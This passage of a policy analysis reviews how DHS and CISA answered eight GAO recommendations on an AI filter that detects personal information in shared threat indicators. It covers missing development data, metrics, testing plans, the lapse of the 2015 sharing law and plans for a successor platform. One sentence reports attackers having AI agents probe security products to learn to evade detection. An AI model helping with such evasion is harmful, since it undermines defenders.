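DHS's promises mostly repeat GAO's wording. For Recommendation 4, GAO reports that DHS promised to document the sources of the development data, but gives no explanation of how CISA would do this when the records were gone.

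### How GAO follows up

GAO cannot order an agency to carry out a recommendation. A recommendation stays open until GAO confirms that the agency has acted, or closes it for another reason, such as that it no longer applies. Congress, which has more power, can write a recommendation into law, hold hearings or withhold money, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

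In that letter, dated July 20, GAO counted 507 open recommendations to DHS. It classed 39 as priorities, meaning they could significantly improve how the government operates. The eight cannot be among the 39 because GAO had already closed them. GAO's July 2025 list of 43 open recommendations for the department's chief information officer also did not include any of the eight, although it did include three from the December 2023 review of AI at civilian agencies.

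According to GAO, DHS had implemented 86% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77% for the government as a whole. DHS produced the evidence for these eight in under a year, but they were fairly easy because a written document would largely satisfy each one and none required replacing a system.

### Checking that an entry is AI

DHS agreed to Recommendation 1 and said that CTOD had updated its review process in fall 2023. The department had expanded its internal repository of AI uses, created a new process for approving additions and set up ways to identify new uses. These changes would help with missing entries, but GAO had found that nobody confirmed whether the listed systems were AI, and its summary of DHS's reply mentions no check for that.

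DHS also promised to make the review more rigorous and issued guidance in October 2024. Under the guidance, as GAO describes it, an inventory manager in each component is responsible for the accuracy of the component's entries. The manager must consult senior AI officials and people with technical and operational knowledge of each use about whether it belongs in the inventory. A DHS Inventory Lead then reviews the submissions for completeness and accuracy on the Chief Technology Officer's behalf.

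This process would probably have revealed the disagreement over AS&F earlier, because the manager would have had to ask the people who ran it. But the component still makes the first judgment, as it did in 2022, and GAO mentions no test for deciding whether something is AI. The legal definition is so broad that two competent managers could still disagree about whether a system that follows fixed rules is AI.

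The closure also seems to conflict with the Inspector General's finding, released in early 2025, that DHS had no formal process for validating its AI data. Both could be right if the Inspector General's staff gathered their evidence before the guidance came out, or if DHS components were slow to follow it.

### Documenting data that no longer exist

CISA could not carry out Recommendation 4 as written unless the old data was found. It could have written an account of the loss, covering what staff remembered, what the three-year retention policy had removed and which versions of the filter were affected. This would have taken little effort and stopped later managers from assuming that someone knew the missing details, but it would not have helped anyone judge the filter.

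New tests would be more useful. CISA could have analysts mark all the PII in a sample of real submissions by hand, then measure how much of it the filter catches. This would not show where the original data came from, but it would give auditors most of what they want from that information, which is some assurance that the filter works on the names likely to appear in submissions. Rebuilding the filter with documented data would fully satisfy the recommendation but cost more.

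GAO describes none of these in its reasons for closing Recommendation 4. It relied on a January 2025 design document, which GAO says covers the sources and origins of the filter's data. The document describes how outside partners send threat information to CISA in a format the filter can read. That is the data the filter screens, but GAO had asked about the data CISA used to develop it.

Judging by the published explanation, GAO should have kept the recommendation open or stated that the original records were gone. One argument for closing it is that the submissions analysts correct may also serve as training data, so their origin is worth recording. But GAO does not make this argument, and it would not cover the original data.

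Recommendation 5 is harder to judge. CISA wrote a report on the filter's results, using measures such as the rate of false detections and the time from detection to dissemination. These measures describe the filter's output more than the reliability of the data behind it. But CISA also told GAO that it regularly tests whether the filter detects sample PII in a variety of name and number formats. These tests are the closest thing in GAO's account of the follow-up to a check on what the filter misses. GAO doesn't give their results, and the samples may still differ from what partners send.

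### Metrics, roles, testing and monitoring

CISA's response to the remaining recommendations was more straightforward. For Recommendation 2, it created a dashboard that analysts check monthly. According to GAO, the dashboard shows how many times the filter has detected PII, how often the filter was wrong and how long an indicator takes to go out after a detection. The last figure gives CISA the measure of timeliness it had lacked. But because it is counted from detection, it measures how long flagged indicators wait, not how much time the filter saves overall.

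CISA also wrote procedures for optimizing the filter, including its configuration and use of computing resources (Recommendation 6), and a monitoring plan with set procedures and frequencies (Recommendation 8). The plan was a change of position, because officials had told GAO that they did not write plans for components this small.

For Recommendation 3, CISA defined who does what, including the privacy office's oversight reviews. GAO had also asked for a definition of who is delegated the authority to make decisions, but does not mention this in its reasons for closing the recommendation.

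Under the new testing procedures (Recommendation 7), testers must confirm that the filter detected PII and resolve any failure. CISA names the filter's reliance on human review as a limitation. Fields with only one type of PII get no human review, which is presumably a bigger limitation.

Much of this evidence consists of plans and procedures, which is reasonable given that GAO had mostly complained about missing documents. But it doesn't show whether CISA still follows them. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts and blamed lower "staffing and dollars". An agency with fewer staff and less money could easily neglect the upkeep of a small privacy filter.

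### The uncertain future of AIS

The filter exists to serve AIS, and CISA has not settled AIS's long-term future. In September 2025, four days before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire, the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported that CISA had no final plan for running the service afterwards. Officials produced an outline only after the OIG finished its fieldwork, and CISA's senior leaders had not approved it, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA replied that it had no near-term plans to discontinue the service and promised to finish weighing its costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

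AIS had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024. The number of indicators they shared fell from about 12 million in 2020 to 0.8 million in 2022, when a major federal contributor stopped taking part. It was back above 10 million in 2024, mostly because of one private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

CISA cut back human review because there was too much data, but in 2022 AIS shared less than a fifth as many indicators as in 2018, when CISA deployed the version with the current rule. Analysts could perhaps have resumed checking more cases, though the number of indicators is only a rough guide to how many contain PII. The 2024 surge came mostly from a contributor that joined after GAO published its audit, so earlier tests may not reliably show how the filter performs now.

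The 2015 act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, at first only until January 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). Under the latest of several short extensions, it runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

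Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal of the act, insisting that Congress also bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsors two bills that would extend the act through fiscal year 2035. GAO addressed its audit to both senators, and their committee would be an obvious place for a hearing on how DHS has followed up on it.

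The act gives companies legal protection when they share threat information, so another lapse could reduce what AIS receives. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing so far, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers. CISA would still have some privacy duties after a lapse, because the Privacy Act of 1974 also applies to AIS and does not expire.

AIS is probably still running. CISA's web page *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* described it as a current service in September 2025, the same month the OIG published CISA's assurance. It is unclear whether CISA finished the evaluation due in June 2026. CISA was still writing documents for the filter in January 2025, and it is unclear whether DHS's current AI inventory still lists the filter as in use.

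### What retiring the filter would mean

CISA's *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* announced that the agency would start consolidating its threat-sharing services in 2024 under the Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) program. CISA explained that AIS originally prioritized speed, but security staff now also want context and precision. DHS OIG reported that officials plan to integrate AIS into the TIES platform if AIS continues. Defense Daily's *CISA Solicits For Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Platform* reported that CISA has invited bids for an initial version. HigherGov's *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform* gave a forecast contract value of $50 million to $100 million, with an award expected around April 2026.

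GAO has closed all eight recommendations, so it would have nothing left to follow up if CISA moved AIS to the new platform and retired the filter. If any were still open, GAO could close them as "no longer valid", a status that doesn't mean an agency fixed the problem. GAO closed a recommendation this way when it concerned a chemical-plant security program whose legal authority had lapsed, according to its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025).

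A replacement filter would need its own records of data, testing and monitoring, and seven of the eight recommendations name only Automated PII Detection. But CISA could record the new filter's development data from the start, which it can no longer do for the old one.

### AI at CISA beyond the filter

GAO rated one tool, while DHS's 2024 inventory listed 15 uses of AI at CISA. The technology has also changed a lot since CISA began developing the filter in 2015. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment published in November, describes defenders using generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code and to search large amounts of network data. Attackers use AI too. In a case from June 2026, they had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to learn how to avoid detection.

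GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense. A filter for names is much easier to assess, because someone can count the names it caught and missed. CISA's difficulty in documenting even this kind of tool suggests that auditors will have more trouble with newer tools.

The assessment offers 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information and validating the output of AI cybersecurity tools before and during deployment. CISA had no record of validating its filter's output before deployment. GAO presents the options for policymakers to consider, not as recommendations to DHS, so the department does not have to accept or reject any of them.
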